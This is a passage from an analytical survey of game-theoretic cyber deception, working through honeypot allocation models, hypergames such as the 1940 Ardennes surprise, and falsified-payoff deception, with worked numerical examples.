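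The defender needs fewer honeypots if the attacker also mistakes some real servers for honeypots. If the share of real servers mistaken this way is f, the number needed is 40(1 − f)/(1 − d). For example, 64 honeypots can deter an attacker who recognises half the honeypots but wrongly avoids a fifth of the real servers.

### Honeypots as signals

In these calculations, a honeypot looks like any other machine unless the attacker detects it. Thomas Carroll and Daniel Grosu published a signalling game in 2011 in which the defender also decides how each machine looks. It can disguise a honeypot as a normal machine or a normal machine as a honeypot. The attacker knows what share of the machines are honeypots, sees how a machine looks, and then attacks, withdraws, or spends resources to test the machine first.

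Pawlick and Zhu (2015), in *Deception by Design*, adapted this game by replacing the paid test with a detector that sometimes gives evidence of deception. Both sides know how reliable the detector is. Many honeypots are virtual machines, so one real technique of this kind is to time processor instructions that run more slowly on a virtual machine.

The game in their example is not zero-sum. The attacker gains 15 from a normal machine and loses 22 on a honeypot. The defender gains 5 from observing an attack on a honeypot, gains 1 when a normal machine survives, and loses 10 when the attacker compromises one.

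Without a detector, the defender's descriptions carry no information, as in a babbling equilibrium, so the attacker considers only the proportion of honeypots. It attacks every computer if that proportion is below 15/(15 + 22), or 40.5%, and none if it is above.

The defender's average payoff per machine therefore drops sharply at the threshold, from 0.59 with 59% normal machines to −4 with 60%. The attacker's payoff hardly changes there, which Pawlick and Zhu consider a danger. At 59%, an attacker who wanted to do harm could attack everything at an expected loss of only 0.17, and the defender would lose about 4.4. A few extra honeypots protect against such an attacker at little loss to the defender.

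### Why a better-informed attacker can help the defender

Pawlick and Zhu then give the attacker a weak detector, which flags 80% of disguised machines but also 50% of undisguised ones. They also study a stronger detector, with rates of 90% and 30%. Solving the game with their payoffs gives the following averages for the defender.

| Share of normal machines | No detector | Weak detector | Stronger detector | Perfect detector |
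|---|---|---|---|---|
| 40% | 0.40 | 0.40 | −2.15 | −4.00 |
| 50% | 0.50 | −1.92 | −3.00 | −5.00 |
| 60% | −4.00 | −2.69 | −3.85 | −6.00 |
| 70% | −5.50 | −3.46 | −4.70 | −7.00 |
| 80% | −7.00 | −7.00 | −5.55 | −8.00 |

At 50%, the weak detector hurts the defender, because an attacker who would otherwise stay away picks out some machines to attack. But at 60% and 70%, the defender is better off when the attacker has the detector.

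The reason is that an attacker with no detector attacks every machine at those proportions, while an attacker with the weak detector attacks only 62% of normal machines and 38% of honeypots in equilibrium. The defender observes fewer attacks on honeypots, losing 5 for each one missed, but the attacker also spares 38% of the normal machines, and each spared machine raises the defender's payoff by 11 (from −10 to 1). With 60% normal machines, the defender gains 2.5 on average from the spared machines and loses 1.2 from the missed observations.

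The attacker also benefits. Its average payoff at 60% rises from 0.2 to 2.15, mostly because it attacks fewer honeypots. Both sides can gain because the attacker loses 22 when it attacks a honeypot, while the defender gains only 5.

This result is less encouraging if the defender can choose how many honeypots to install. If the attacker has no detector, the defender does best with just over 40% honeypots and earns 0.59. Against the weak detector, it needs 52% to deter the attacker and earns 0.48, and against the stronger one it needs 67% and earns 0.33. With 20 normal machines, that means 14, 22 and 41 honeypots. So the attacker's detector helps the defender only when there are too few honeypots to deter even an attacker who has no detector.

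The number of honeypots needed also depends on the type of disguise. Against the weak detector, 22 honeypots are enough if the defender makes every machine look like a honeypot, including the real ones, but it needs 35 if it makes every machine look real. When everything looks real, the attacker searches for machines that raise no alarm, and a normal machine is 2.5 times as likely as a honeypot to raise none (50% against 20%). When everything looks like a honeypot, the attacker searches for machines that do raise an alarm, and a normal machine is only 1.6 times as likely to raise one (80% against 50%).

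### When the real machines can't pretend

A real server often can't look like a honeypot, because it has work to do. *Optimal Honeypot Ratio and Convergent Fictitious-Play Learning in Signaling Games* (Xu, Chen and colleagues, 2025) studies this problem for cyber-physical systems, such as the computers that run power grids or factories. In its model, real machines look busy a fixed share of the time and quiet otherwise. The defender can't change that share but can choose whether a honeypot looks busy or quiet.

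In one numerical example, the attacker gains 30 from attacking a busy real machine and 10 from a quiet one, but loses 110 on a busy honeypot and 20 on a quiet one. The defender loses 5 for each honeypot it maintains and another 80 for each one it makes look busy. An attack on a busy honeypot gives the defender information worth 100, and an attack on a quiet one gives information worth 10.

If half of the real machines are busy, there are three regimes:

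| Honeypots as a share of all machines | How honeypots look | Attacks on busy machines | Attacks on quiet machines |
|---|---|---|---|
| Under 12% | Always busy | 100% | 100% |
| 12% to 28% | Busy or quiet at random | 90% | 100% |
| Over 28% | Busy or quiet at random | 80% | None |

The boundaries follow from applying the same rule as before to busy and quiet machines separately. Of the 20 real machines, 10 are busy and 10 are quiet. The attacker becomes indifferent about attacking a busy machine when there are 10 × 30/110 = 2.7 busy honeypots, and about attacking a quiet one when there are 10 × 10/20 = 5 quiet honeypots. The first boundary is at 2.7 honeypots and the second is at 2.7 + 5 = 7.7.

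Xu and colleagues prove that the best share always lies at one of these two boundaries. Below the second boundary, the attacker still strikes honeypots often enough that each one saves the defender at least what it costs. Above it, an extra honeypot costs 5 and doesn't change what the attacker does. In the example, the best share is just over 28%, which reduces the defender's average loss per real machine from 30 to 17.9.

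With these payoffs, the formulas from Xu and colleagues make the upper boundary better however busy the real machines are. When the machines are busy 85% of the time, for example, the formulas give a loss of 28.7 at the upper boundary and 33.5 at the lower one. This contradicts the paper's report that the lower boundary becomes the better choice once real machines are busy at least 79% of the time.

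In the last regime, the attacker attacks 80% of the busy machines. This rate is the cost of making a honeypot look busy, 80, divided by the 100 that the disguise can earn. If the attacker attacked less often, the disguise would not be worth its cost, so no honeypot would look busy and all the busy machines would be real. If looking busy cost only 20, the attack rate would fall to 20% and the defender's loss to 5.9. By this calculation, reducing the cost of the disguise helps the defender far more than adding honeypots.

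### Which machines to imitate

Other honeypot models are Stackelberg games. Pawlick, Colbert and Zhu (2017) note in *A Game-Theoretic Taxonomy and Survey of Defensive Deception for Cybersecurity and Privacy* that security models often make the defender the leader because they assume the attacker will observe the defender's strategy.

Machines differ in value, so the defender has to decide how valuable each honeypot should look. Pibil, Lisy and colleagues added this decision to earlier honeypot games in *Game Theoretic Model of Strategic Honeypot Allocation in Computer Networks* (2012). They also let the attacker probe several machines before choosing one to attack.

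The most valuable machine isn't always the best one to copy. Suppose a network has two real machines, worth 10 and 7, and that hitting a honeypot earns the attacker nothing. If one honeypot looks like the first machine, attacking that type gives only an even chance of getting 10, so the attacker chooses the machine worth 7 instead. A second honeypot of the same type would achieve nothing, because the attacker is already avoiding that type. If the second honeypot imitates the machine worth 7, the attacker goes back to the first type, for an expected gain of 5.

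Real attacks also take several steps. In *Optimal Network Security Hardening Using Attack Graph Games*, Durkota, Lisý and colleagues represent them with attack graphs, which record what an intruder must achieve before each step becomes possible. Each step has a cost and a probability of success.

In one of their graphs, the attacker can get into a network with an infected email, which costs 2 and works 23% of the time, or by breaking through the firewall, which costs 5 and works 27% of the time. Getting in is worth 100. From there, it can try to reach a database worth 1,000. A remote exploit costs 5 and works 45% of the time. If that fails, it can spend 11 building a list of likely passwords and 9 trying them, with a 21% chance of success.

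The attacker's best plan is to send the email first, try the firewall if that fails, and then use the remote exploit before guessing passwords. This plan is worth 279. If the defender adds one fake copy of the database, half of the attackers who reach that stage will pick the fake one, and the defender will stop them. The plan's value drops to about 157, but the attacker should still follow the same steps.

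Durkota and colleagues then look for the best honeypots in a typical small-business network. The database is worth 5,000 and a server on the way to it is worth 2,500. The first honeypot should imitate the server, because that protects both machines. The second should imitate the gateway for remote users, which is another bottleneck, and only the third should imitate the database.

If a honeypot costs 2% of the value of the machine it imitates, the defender should install six, and if it costs 1%, nine. Placing honeypots at random roughly doubles the loss. Six is few compared with the 40 in the first example, partly because the important machines in this network are one of a kind, so adding a single fake server makes half the servers fake. The defender is also trying only to interrupt the attack, not to deter it altogether.

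### A machine that looks too good to be true

The attacker in that model knows how many honeypots of each type there are. In *Case Studies of Network Defense with Attack Graph Games* (2016), Durkota, Lisý and colleagues model a less certain attacker. Their network comes from a Swedish cyber-defence exercise and represents a television company. The attacker wants to control a studio computer worth 1,000. It knows part of the network but is unsure which of several other computers exist.

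One of these, called adtv, would be an attractive way in, and the company has a real, unprotected one. But a company without an adtv would often add a fake one, and the attacker knows this. When the attacker sees a single adtv, it thinks there is a 65% chance that the computer is a honeypot, so it attacks a web server instead.

When the attacker sees two adtv computers, it attacks one of them, because it knows that one is real and accepts a 50% risk of hitting the fake. Adding a honeypot therefore makes the real machine more likely to be attacked. The defender still adds the honeypot 75% of the time, as part of a strategy that also uses honeypots elsewhere.

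The attacker reasons correctly and has no false belief about the defender's strategy. The real machine is protected by what the defender would have done in other networks. This works only if the attacker knows the defender's strategy. An attacker who had never considered that adtv might be fake would attack it.

### Disguising the whole network

Before attacking, intruders usually scan a network to learn which operating systems and programs its machines run. *Game Theoretic Deception and Threat Screening for Cyber Security* (Schlenker, 2018) models a defender that falsifies the scan results. In this Cyber Deception Game, every machine has a true configuration, which determines its value to the attacker, and an observed one, which the defender chooses. Some disguises are impossible, and others cost money. A Windows server might pass for an older Windows server but not for a Linux one.

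The attacker can't distinguish between machines that look the same, so it picks the appearance with the highest average value and attacks one of those machines at random. The game is zero-sum. The defender must choose a single arrangement rather than randomise, because administrators rarely reconfigure their networks.

Suppose there are three machines, worth 10, 6 and 0. The machine worth 10 can only look like type X, and the one worth 6 can only look like type Y. The worthless machine can look like either.

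| Appearance of the worthless machine | Average value of X | Average value of Y | Attacker who knows the strategy gets |
|---|---|---|---|
| X | 5 | 6 | 6 |
| Y | 10 | 3 | 10 |

The defender should make the worthless machine look like X. An attacker who could see through the disguise would get 10, so the gain from deception is 4.

Schlenker proves that the defender's loss against such an attacker is at least the average value of all the machines, which is 5.33 here, because the best-looking group must be worth at least the overall average. As with the sensors in the game with three defence units, deception can at most make the attacker's information useless. The defender reaches this limit if it can make all the machines look identical.

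The limit doesn't apply to a naive attacker, which Schlenker defines as one that has fixed preferences over appearances and doesn't know about the disguises. For instance, it might rank machines using a public list of known vulnerabilities. If it always prefers Y and the defender makes the worthless machine look like Y, the attacker gets only 3, less than it would get by choosing at random.

But counting on a naive attacker is risky, because an attacker that knows the strategy will attack X and get 10. The safer arrangement loses 6 to either kind of attacker, so the defender should gamble only if it thinks the probability that the attacker is naive is above 4/7 (about 57%).

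In Schlenker's simulations, too, strategies designed for a naive attacker do far better against one than the safe strategies do, but much worse against an attacker who knows them. Durkota and colleagues found a similar trade-off when they used survey answers to model typical human attackers. A defence tailored to those attackers lost 111 on average, compared with 189 for the game-theoretic defence. Against the best possible attack, however, the tailored defence lost 302, compared with 207 for the game-theoretic one.

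### How hard the games are to solve

Even with complete information, the best disguise can be hard to find. Schlenker proves that the problem is NP-hard against an attacker who knows the strategy, so no known method solves every case in time polynomial in the size of the network. The proof shows that a general solution would also solve the partition problem of dividing a list of numbers into two groups with equal sums.

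If the attacker is naive and the defender has no budget limit, a fast method solves the problem exactly. For each appearance the attacker might choose, the defender works out which machines to give that appearance. With a budget limit, this problem is NP-hard too.

A simpler method takes the machines one at a time in random order, gives each the disguise that keeps the value of the attacker's best option as low as possible, and repeats this for many different orders. In an example with four machines, one bad order lets the attacker get 40, when the best arrangement would allow only 21. With 1,000 orders, however, the method's average loss on Schlenker's randomly generated networks was only 1.7% to 5.9% higher than the best possible, depending on the size of the network. In another test, it found the best arrangement in 142 of 150 networks with 10 machines and in 96 of 150 with 20.

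The attacker has a similar difficulty. Durkota and colleagues note that finding the best plan in an attack graph is NP-hard, although their program solved graphs with a few dozen possible actions, sometimes in under a second. An attacker who can't find the best plan may be easier to stop but harder to predict, because the defender's calculation assumes that the attacker will find it.

### Where the payoffs come from

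The payoffs in most of these models are invented. Hossain and Calboreanu (2026), in *From Reconnaissance to Response*, criticize both Carroll and Grosu's game and the Cyber Deception Game for this. They propose estimating payoffs from real breaches, and use the 2023 attack on MGM Resorts, which refused to pay a ransom and lost over $100 million. Their simulation gives an expected annual loss of $92.6 million for a company in MGM's position.

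This kind of data helps determine what the defender stands to lose. But the number of honeypots needed for deterrence depends on the attacker's payoffs, especially how much the attacker loses by hitting a honeypot. In the first example, with g = 10 and 20 real servers, the defender needs 40 honeypots if that loss is 5, 200 if it is 1, and 2,000 if it is 0.1. Someone who attacks from a stolen account with automated tools may lose very little when a defender blocks the account. Honeypots can then still alert the defender, but they won't deter the attacker.

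Models in which honeypots interrupt an attack seem less sensitive to errors in their inputs. Durkota and colleagues gave the defender wrong values for the costs, success probabilities and rewards in the attack graph. With errors of up to 30% in all of them, the defender's loss with six honeypots was only about 17% higher than it would have been with the correct values. Errors in the success probabilities mattered most, and errors in the attacker's costs hardly mattered. However, the errors were random and the graph itself was correct, so the result doesn't cover a defender that has missed a whole route into its network. Hypergame models can represent that case.

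### Attackers who aren't on the list

A defender rarely knows who is attacking. In *Adaptive Honeypot Allocation in Multi-Attacker Networks via Bayesian Stackelberg Games*, Park and Dagher (2025) therefore give the defender a list of possible attacker types, with different skills and targets, and a prior probability for each. As it observes the attackers, the defender updates these probabilities and moves its honeypots to match. In simulations of networks of up to 500 machines, the attackers' success rate fell to zero within a few rounds.

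The method depends on the list of attacker types being complete. Bayes' rule can't raise a probability that starts at zero, so the defender will never suspect a type it left out. It will become increasingly confident in whichever listed type behaves most similarly, and will place its honeypots for that type. A capable attacker might imitate a listed type in the early rounds to draw the honeypots away from its real target.

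### Decoys that stop being believable

Durkota and colleagues assume that a honeypot looks exactly like the machine it copies. Pawlick and Zhu assume that attackers can detect honeypots, but at a fixed rate known to both sides. In practice, the rate changes when somebody publishes a new test for honeypots, and the defender may not find out until attackers have used it.

An attacker may also recognise all the honeypots at once. In the first example, 80 honeypots could deter an attacker who recognised half of them. That calculation works if every attacker recognises about half. Suppose instead that the honeypots all run the same software, and that half of attackers have a tool that detects it. No number of these honeypots would deter those attackers, because they can identify every one. The other attackers recognise none, and 41 honeypots would deter them. The detection rate is 50% in both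 cases, but in the second the defender should stop at 41 and expect half of its attackers to get through. Adding a second kind of honeypot that the tool doesn't detect would help more than adding more of the first kind.

Keeping decoys convincing also takes hardware, software and administrators' time, as Durkota and colleagues point out, and Schlenker notes that false answers to scans can slow the network for legitimate users. Hossain and Calboreanu cite a 2014 field study by Ahmad and colleagues, which found that all the organisations it examined relied on preventive measures such as perimeter controls and hardly used deception, which was too complex to operate. The models in this section usually assign each honeypot a fixed cost or none, so they probably make honeypots look more attractive than many administrators find them.

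## The fall of France in 1940: opponents who see different games

A defender that has missed a route into its network is much like France in May 1940. The French expected the main German attack to come through Belgium or against the Maginot Line, the fortifications on the German border. It came between the two, through the wooded hills of the Ardennes. German troops crossed the River Meuse three days later. According to Cranfield University's *The Art of Organisational Resilience*, this crossing triggered the collapse of the Allied forces.

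Peter Bennett proposed the hypergame in 1977, and in 1979 he and M. R. Dando applied it to the fall of France, its first use on a real event. *A Temporal Framework for Hypergame Analysis of Cyber Physical Systems* (Kovach, 2016) reproduces the two games they described. In each cell, the first number is Germany's payoff and the second is France's. The numbers only rank the outcomes, and higher is better.

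This is the game as France saw it:

| | France masses in the south | France masses in the north |
|---|---|---|
| Germany attacks the Maginot Line | 1, 4 | 2, 3 |
| Germany attacks through Belgium | 4, 1 | 3, 2 |

Germany does better by attacking in Belgium whatever France does, so France should expect an attack there and mass its forces in the north. These two choices form the game's only equilibrium.

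Germany saw a larger game:

| | France masses in the south | France masses in the north | France holds a strong centre |
|---|---|---|---|
| Germany attacks the Maginot Line | 1, 4 | 2, 3 | 2, 3 |
| Germany attacks through Belgium | 4, 1 | 3, 2 | 3, 2 |
| Germany attacks through the Ardennes | 3, 2 | 5, 0 | 2, 3 |

If both sides had seen this second table, France would have held a strong centre, Germany would have attacked through Belgium, and the payoffs would again have been 3 and 2. But Germany expected France to overlook the Ardennes and mass its forces in the north, so it attacked through the Ardennes and got its best possible outcome. Both sides chose sensibly given what they saw, but France's table didn't include the outcome that occurred.

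The two payoffs in each cell add up to 5, so this is in effect a zero-sum game. In France's own table, massing in the north yields at least 2, so France thinks it has secured that much. In the full table, the same choice guarantees it nothing, because a security value holds only against the moves included in the calculation.

The attack was still a gamble for Germany. If the payoffs are treated as amounts, Germany's average payoff from attacking through the Ardennes is 5c + 2(1 − c), where c is the probability that France masses in the north rather than holding the centre. This is better than the 3 available in Belgium only if c is above 1/3.

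The table makes the French mistake look worse than it probably was. A strong centre does as well as massing in the north against the other two attacks, so France should have chosen it if French planners thought an attack through the Ardennes was at all possible. In reality, strengthening the centre would have left fewer troops elsewhere. Bennett and Dando also knew how the campaign had ended when they chose the two games, which makes the model's success in explaining it less impressive.

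### What each side knows about the other's picture

Trencsenyi, Mensfelt and Stathis (2025), in *A Survey on Hypergame Theory*, define a hypergame as H = (N, {Gᵢ}), where N is the set of players and Gᵢ is the game as player i sees it. Each perceived game has three parts:

Gᵢ = (Nᵢ, Aᵢ, Rᵢ).

Nᵢ is the set of players that player i thinks are involved, Aᵢ is the set of combinations of actions i thinks are possible, and Rᵢ is how i thinks each player ranks the outcomes. Player i can be wrong about any of these.

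*Modeling Deception In Information Security As A Hypergame*, a primer by Gutierrez, Almeshekah and colleagues (2016), sorts the errors into three kinds. A player can miss something that exists, as France did. It can see something that doesn't exist, like the Germans who counted Patton's fictitious army group, or a system administrator who hunts for an intruder after a false alarm. Or it can misinterpret what it sees, like an employee who sends source code to a colleague who seems helpful but is a spy.

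Hypergames also have levels, which depend on who knows that the players see different games. At level zero, everyone sees the same game. At the first level, players see different games but nobody realises it. At the second, at least one player knows that another may see a different game and takes this into account. At the third, a player also considers what its opponent believes about other players' views of the game. Trencsenyi and colleagues stop there because people seldom reason more than three levels deep.

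Explaining the 1940 surprise requires a second-level hypergame. To solve a first-level hypergame, one takes each player's move from the equilibrium of the game that player perceives. In this case, France would mass in the north, and Germany, expecting France to see the full table and hold the centre, would attack through Belgium, as France predicted. Knowing about the Ardennes route would have gained Germany nothing unless it also knew, or guessed, that France was ignoring that route.

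At the third level, if France had realised that Germany thought France was ignoring the Ardennes, it could have quietly strengthened the centre and let the attack come. Germany's payoff would then have been 2 instead of 5. According to the primer, Takahashi and colleagues used a hypergame with several levels to model the Normandy landings because the Germans expected the Allies to try to deceive them.

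### Hedging against having misjudged the opponent

Russell Vane developed a version of hypergames for a player who isn't sure how its opponent sees the game. The player lists several possibilities, works out what the opponent would do in each, and gives each one a probability. Together these produce a forecast of the opponent's move. The player also chooses a number g between 0 and 1, which Vane called the fear of being outguessed. The hypergame expected utility of a strategy is

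(1 − g) × (expected payoff against the forecast) + g × (payoff in the worst case).

Suppose Germany thinks there is an 80% chance that France sees only the small game and will mass in the north, and a 20% chance that it sees the full game and will hold the centre. If the payoffs are again treated as amounts, the calculation is as follows.

| | Against the forecast | Worst case | Utility if g = 0.3 | Utility if g = 0.7 |
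|---|---|---|---|---|
| Attack through Belgium | 3 | 3 | 3 | 3 |
| Attack through the Ardennes | 0.8 × 5 + 0.2 × 2 = 4.4 | 2 | 3.68 | 2.72 |

Germany should choose the Ardennes as long as g is below about 58%. Above that, it should attack through Belgium, the safe equilibrium choice. According to Trencsenyi and colleagues, strategies chosen this way can do better than the standard equilibrium if the player's beliefs about its opponent are accurate. However, the formula doesn't determine g, and the value chosen can change where Germany should attack.

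This kind of hedging would not have helped France. In France's own table, massing in the north scores 2 against the expected attack and 2 in the worst case, while massing in the south scores 1 in both, so France would have massed in the north for any value of g. Vane's method protects a player that misjudges which known move its opponent will make, but the worst case can't include a move that the player hasn't thought of.

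### Deceiving without being noticed

Germany's best move also ended the deception, because France could see where the attack was coming from once it began. A deceiver that wants to keep exploiting a false belief has to avoid exposing it. *Stealthy strategies for deception in hypergames with asymmetric information* (Gharesifard and Cortés, 2011) studies a deceiver that has privileged information about its target, the mark. A stealthy deceiver makes only moves that don't contradict the mark's beliefs. It can do this without predicting the mark perfectly, since the model gives it only probabilities for what the mark will do. Gharesifard and Cortés returned to the subject in *Stealthy Deception in Hypergames Under Informational Asymmetry* (2014).

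A player may have to give up a better payoff to keep its opponent from noticing a mistake. Germany could have attacked the Maginot Line or Belgium without contradicting France's view of the game, but the better of these was worth only 3 to Germany, the same as if France had understood the game fully. Germany could gain from France's mistake only by making the move that revealed it.

A deceiver can sometimes prepare a surprise while appearing to do something expected. Kovach describes Wright and colleagues' hypergame study of the Suez crisis. In early 1956, Egypt was negotiating with Britain and the United States over a loan for the High Aswan Dam. Western governments saw a Russian loan as Egypt's main alternative. In the study, Egypt's secret alternative was to ask Russia for a loan and, if that failed, to nationalise the Suez Canal. The two plans look the same until Russia refuses. The loan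 fell through, and Egypt took over the canal in July, shocking Western governments.

In the guarding game, the need to avoid detection limits how much a deceiver can gain over time. Suppose the attacker can secretly read the guard's orders every night, and the defender has never considered this. The attacker can then average 4/3 instead of 2/3 by always hitting the unguarded target. But the defender expects attacks to avoid the guard only five times out of nine. On that expectation, ten successes in a row would have a probability of about 0.3%, so the defender would soon become suspicious.

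If the attacker uses the orders on only a quarter of nights, chosen at random, its average payoff is 5/6 and it avoids the guard two thirds of the time. The defender would then need records of about 80 nights to clearly distinguish the difference from chance. If the attacker matches the expected pattern exactly, its payoff falls back to 2/3 and it gains nothing from the stolen orders.

An attacker that uses the orders every night attacks A a third of the time and B two thirds of the time, which are the frequencies the defender expects. So a defender that records only which target was attacked, and not where the guard was, would never notice anything unusual.

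### After the surprise

A planner that has been surprised can add the missing move to its model of the game, so the same trick is unlikely to work twice. France could have used the full table after the Ardennes attack, but by then the outcome was largely settled.

A surprise may also correct the errors of the side that was surprised but not those of the side that caused it. Kovach summarises a study by Hipel and colleagues of the 1982 Falklands War between Britain and Argentina. They modelled the Argentine invasion, the month of negotiations that followed, and the British military response. Before the invasion, Britain thought both sides preferred a peaceful settlement. Afterwards, it corrected this view and put as much pressure on Argentina as it could, but Argentina kept its old view of Britain and took the British warnings for a bluff.

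Some false beliefs are never corrected because the results seem to confirm them. In another of Bennett and Dando's models, two nations both like mutual disarmament best, but each thinks the other would most like to be the only one with arms. Each therefore expects the other to arm, so it arms too. When it sees the other arming, it concludes that it was right. The model has no deceiver, but a stealthy deceiver would want to create this kind of misperception, in which the planner's own response produces the evidence it expects to see.

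The basic theory describes each player's view of the game at one moment and has no rule for revising it. Gharesifard and Cortés, among others, have since proposed ways to update that view as the players observe each other's moves. It's harder to say how planners should prepare for moves they still haven't thought of. They might keep some forces in reserve, but they can't calculate how many they need without knowing what the attack might be.

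### Whether hypergames add anything

Yasuo Sasaki and Kyoichi Kijima argued in 2012 that hypergames can be rewritten as Bayesian games, the standard way to model players who lack information about each other. In a Bayesian game, each player can be one of several types with different payoffs, and the others have probabilities for these types. John Harsanyi had earlier shown how to express other kinds of uncertainty about a game as uncertainty about payoffs, and Sasaki and Kijima applied his method in three steps:

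1. If one player doesn't know that another is taking part, the model includes the other player anyway but gives it only one action, staying out.
2. If a player doesn't know about an action, the model includes it with a payoff so low that nobody would choose it.
3. The remaining differences between the players' pictures are now differences about payoffs, and each possible set of payoffs becomes a type.

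In the 1940 case, this means adding the Ardennes to France's table with a terrible payoff for Germany. France is certain that Germany is a type for which attacking through the Ardennes would be hopeless, but Germany is actually another type. France still masses in the north and Germany still attacks through the Ardennes, so the hypergame adds nothing to the prediction of what the two sides do.

Kovach defends hypergames with several objections. One is that the translation works for the most common kind of equilibrium but may not work for others, which Sasaki and Kijima acknowledge. Another is that a Bayesian game assumes that all players see the same set of possibilities, which Sasaki and Kijima also call hard to accept in real situations. A player who has never thought of an action hasn't assigned it any payoff or probability, not even a low one.

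Kovach also objects that translating a hypergame into a Bayesian game requires probabilities that the hypergame doesn't supply. This is true of Bennett's original version. The objection is weaker for Vane's version, which Kovach prefers, because a player using it also has to assign a probability to each view of the game the opponent might hold.

The difference between an unlikely possibility and a missing one matters most when evidence arrives. Suppose a planner gives an attack through the Ardennes a 5% chance, then receives a report that is 20 times as likely if the attack is coming as if it isn't. Bayes' rule raises the probability to 51%. It would leave a starting probability of zero unchanged, as with the attacker types missing from a honeypot defender's list. A planner who had never thought of the attack might explain the reports away or suddenly realise what they meant. Bayes' rule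 can't describe that realisation, because it only redistributes probability among possibilities already on the list.

It isn't clear that France in 1940 is a good example of a missing possibility. By Kovach's own account, the French discounted the Ardennes because they thought they could stop an attack there. According to the University of Sydney's *Ernest May, 'Strange Victory'*, the historian Ernest May thinks the Allies' major error was to misunderstand German intentions. Both accounts are compatible with the French staff having known about the route and misjudged it.

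A Bayesian model can explain that with a small change to the table. Suppose a strong centre would have lowered France's payoff by half a point if the attack came through Belgium, because fewer troops would have been available there. France should still have massed in the north as long as it thought the chance of an Ardennes attack was less than one in seven. One campaign is not enough evidence to tell this explanation from Bennett and Dando's.

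The two approaches can be combined. Zhang, Cheng and colleagues (2024) study moving target defence, in which a defender keeps changing its system to confuse attackers. They use a Bayesian Stackelberg game to model what the players know they don't know, and a hypergame to model differences in how the players see the situation. This division seems sensible, but only someone who knows how both sides see the situation can write down the hypergame, so it's more useful to a deceiver or a historian than to the planner who lacks that knowledge.

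### Hypergames in cyber-defence

Trencsenyi and colleagues searched Google Scholar for "hypergame theory" and found 380 results as of April 2026. They removed 29 duplicates, 18 papers in other languages, 8 surveys and 202 papers that didn't really use hypergames. Of the remaining 123 papers, 74 used hypergames only to analyse a conflict from outside. In the other 49, hypergames affected how the players in the model reasoned or acted.

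Cybersecurity was the most active field. Of the 49 papers, 33 involved repeated interaction and 16 a single round. Nearly half were purely theoretical, 12 reported experiments and 15 described practical applications, including realistic simulations. Nine of those 15 used simplified versions of the theory, which suggests that the full hierarchy of pictures is hard to use in practice.

In *Foureye*, Wan, Cho and colleagues simulated a network of 500 machines and 75 honeypots. The attacker tries to work its way in and steal data, and each side has eight strategies. Four of the defender's are deceptive: honeypots, false information about vulnerabilities, fake encryption keys and hidden network connections. Both sides choose their strategies using a version of Vane's formula.

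The simulation compares a defender that uses deception with one that doesn't, both when each side knows the other's strategy and when neither is sure of it. The network survived longest when the defender used deception and the players were uncertain, but deception helped even when the attacker knew the defender's strategy.

Part of the deceptive defender's advantage came from surveillance. It let low-risk intruders stay and studied them, which improved its intrusion detection, while the other defender threw them out. The comparison therefore combines the effect of misleading attackers with the effect of watching them. Even the attacker that knew the defender's strategy had at most a 50% chance of recognising a decoy, so the study doesn't test an attacker that can recognise them all.

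Deception did not improve the defender's hypergame expected utility, which is the game's own measure of success. That utility was lowest in the case where the network lasted longest, mainly because deceptive strategies have higher costs. Wan and colleagues conclude that a high utility doesn't necessarily mean a secure system. The utility is therefore an odd thing for the defender to maximise, and whether deception helps depends on which measure one uses.

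Their formula also changes Vane's hedge. It multiplies the worst-case payoff by the probability the player assigns to that case and by the number of moves the opponent has. A disaster the player considers impossible therefore gets no weight, however large g is, even though a hedge would be most useful in that case.

*Cyber Deception for Mission Surveillance via Hypergame-Theoretic Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026), by Wan, Cho and colleagues, applies similar methods to drones. It simulates 15 mission drones surveying an area 750 metres square, accompanied by five honey drones. An attacker on the ground tries to overload up to five drones at a time with malicious traffic, choosing those with stronger signals because they are easier to attack. The honey drones transmit more strongly to draw the attacks. When one is hit, it reports which port the attacker used so that the mission drones can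 change theirs.

A learning program sets the signal strengths, starting with choices that hypergame calculations favour and improving them by trial and error. With this defence, the drones performed up to twice as well on their missions as with existing defences without honey drones. They completed over 95% of their tasks against an attacker that followed a fixed rule, but fewer against attackers that adapted. An attacker that chose targets by hypergame calculations did more damage than the others.

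None of these attackers starts out knowing how the decoys work. Honey drones always transmit 5 decibels more strongly than mission drones. By the study's formula for signal loss, this makes them look about 25% closer than they are. An attacker that knew this rule and could measure the drones' positions could pick out the decoys. An attacker that learns might discover that the strongest signals are poor targets, but only by wasting attacks.

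The study therefore shows the twofold improvement only against attackers that don't know the defender's model, and gives no figure for one that does. If an attacker could identify and ignore the honey drones, the drones would divert no attacks and report no ports. They would still use about a quarter of the fleet's power when all 20 drones were flying, because a honey drone needs about as much energy to stay in the air as a mission drone.

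## Falsified payoffs: a planner given wrong values for its targets

In Bennett and Dando's hypergame, France's table lacked a whole move. A planner can also know every move open to both sides and still have the wrong values for the outcomes. Gould and Vamvoudakis (2025), in *A Novel Framework for Honey-X Deception in Zero-Sum Games*, let the deceiver choose those wrong values. ("Honey-X" extends the idea of a honeypot to other false information that leads an opponent into a choice that suits the deceiver.)

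The deceiver knows the true payoffs, a table G with a row for each of its own actions and a column for each of the planner's. It adds a table of changes, D, and shows the planner G + D. The planner uses the false table to choose its strategy, but both sides receive the payoffs in G. The sizes of the changes in each column can add up to at most Δ, the deceiver's budget. The planner knows Δ but not D.

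The deceiver chooses D and its own strategy x to minimize the planner's average true payoff,

xᵀGy,

where y is the strategy that guarantees the planner the most in the false game G + D. If several strategies are equally good for the planner, the model assumes that it picks the one the deceiver would like best.

### Lying about the two targets

Suppose the defender in the guarding game makes A look worth 1 instead of 2. The attacker then thinks the targets are equally valuable and attacks each half the time. The defender always guards A, so the attacker gets 1/2 on average instead of 2/3. But if the attacker sees through the lie and goes to B, it gets 1. Lying therefore saves the defender 1/6 if the attacker believes it and loses the defender 1/3 if not, so the defender should lie only if it is more than two thirds sure that the attacker will believe it.

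The table compares this with some other lies. The last column assumes that an attacker who doesn't believe the lie always goes to the unguarded target.

| False claim | Attacker chooses A | Defender guards | Attacker gets if it believes the lie | Attacker gets if it doesn't | Confidence the defender needs |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A is worth 1 | 50% | A | 0.50 | 1 | 67% |
| A is worth 3 | 25% | B | 0.50 | 2 | 89% |
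| B is worth 0.1 | 5% | B | 0.10 | 2 | 70% |
| A pays 0.51 even when guarded, and B pays only 0.49 | 100% | A | 0 | 1 | 33% |

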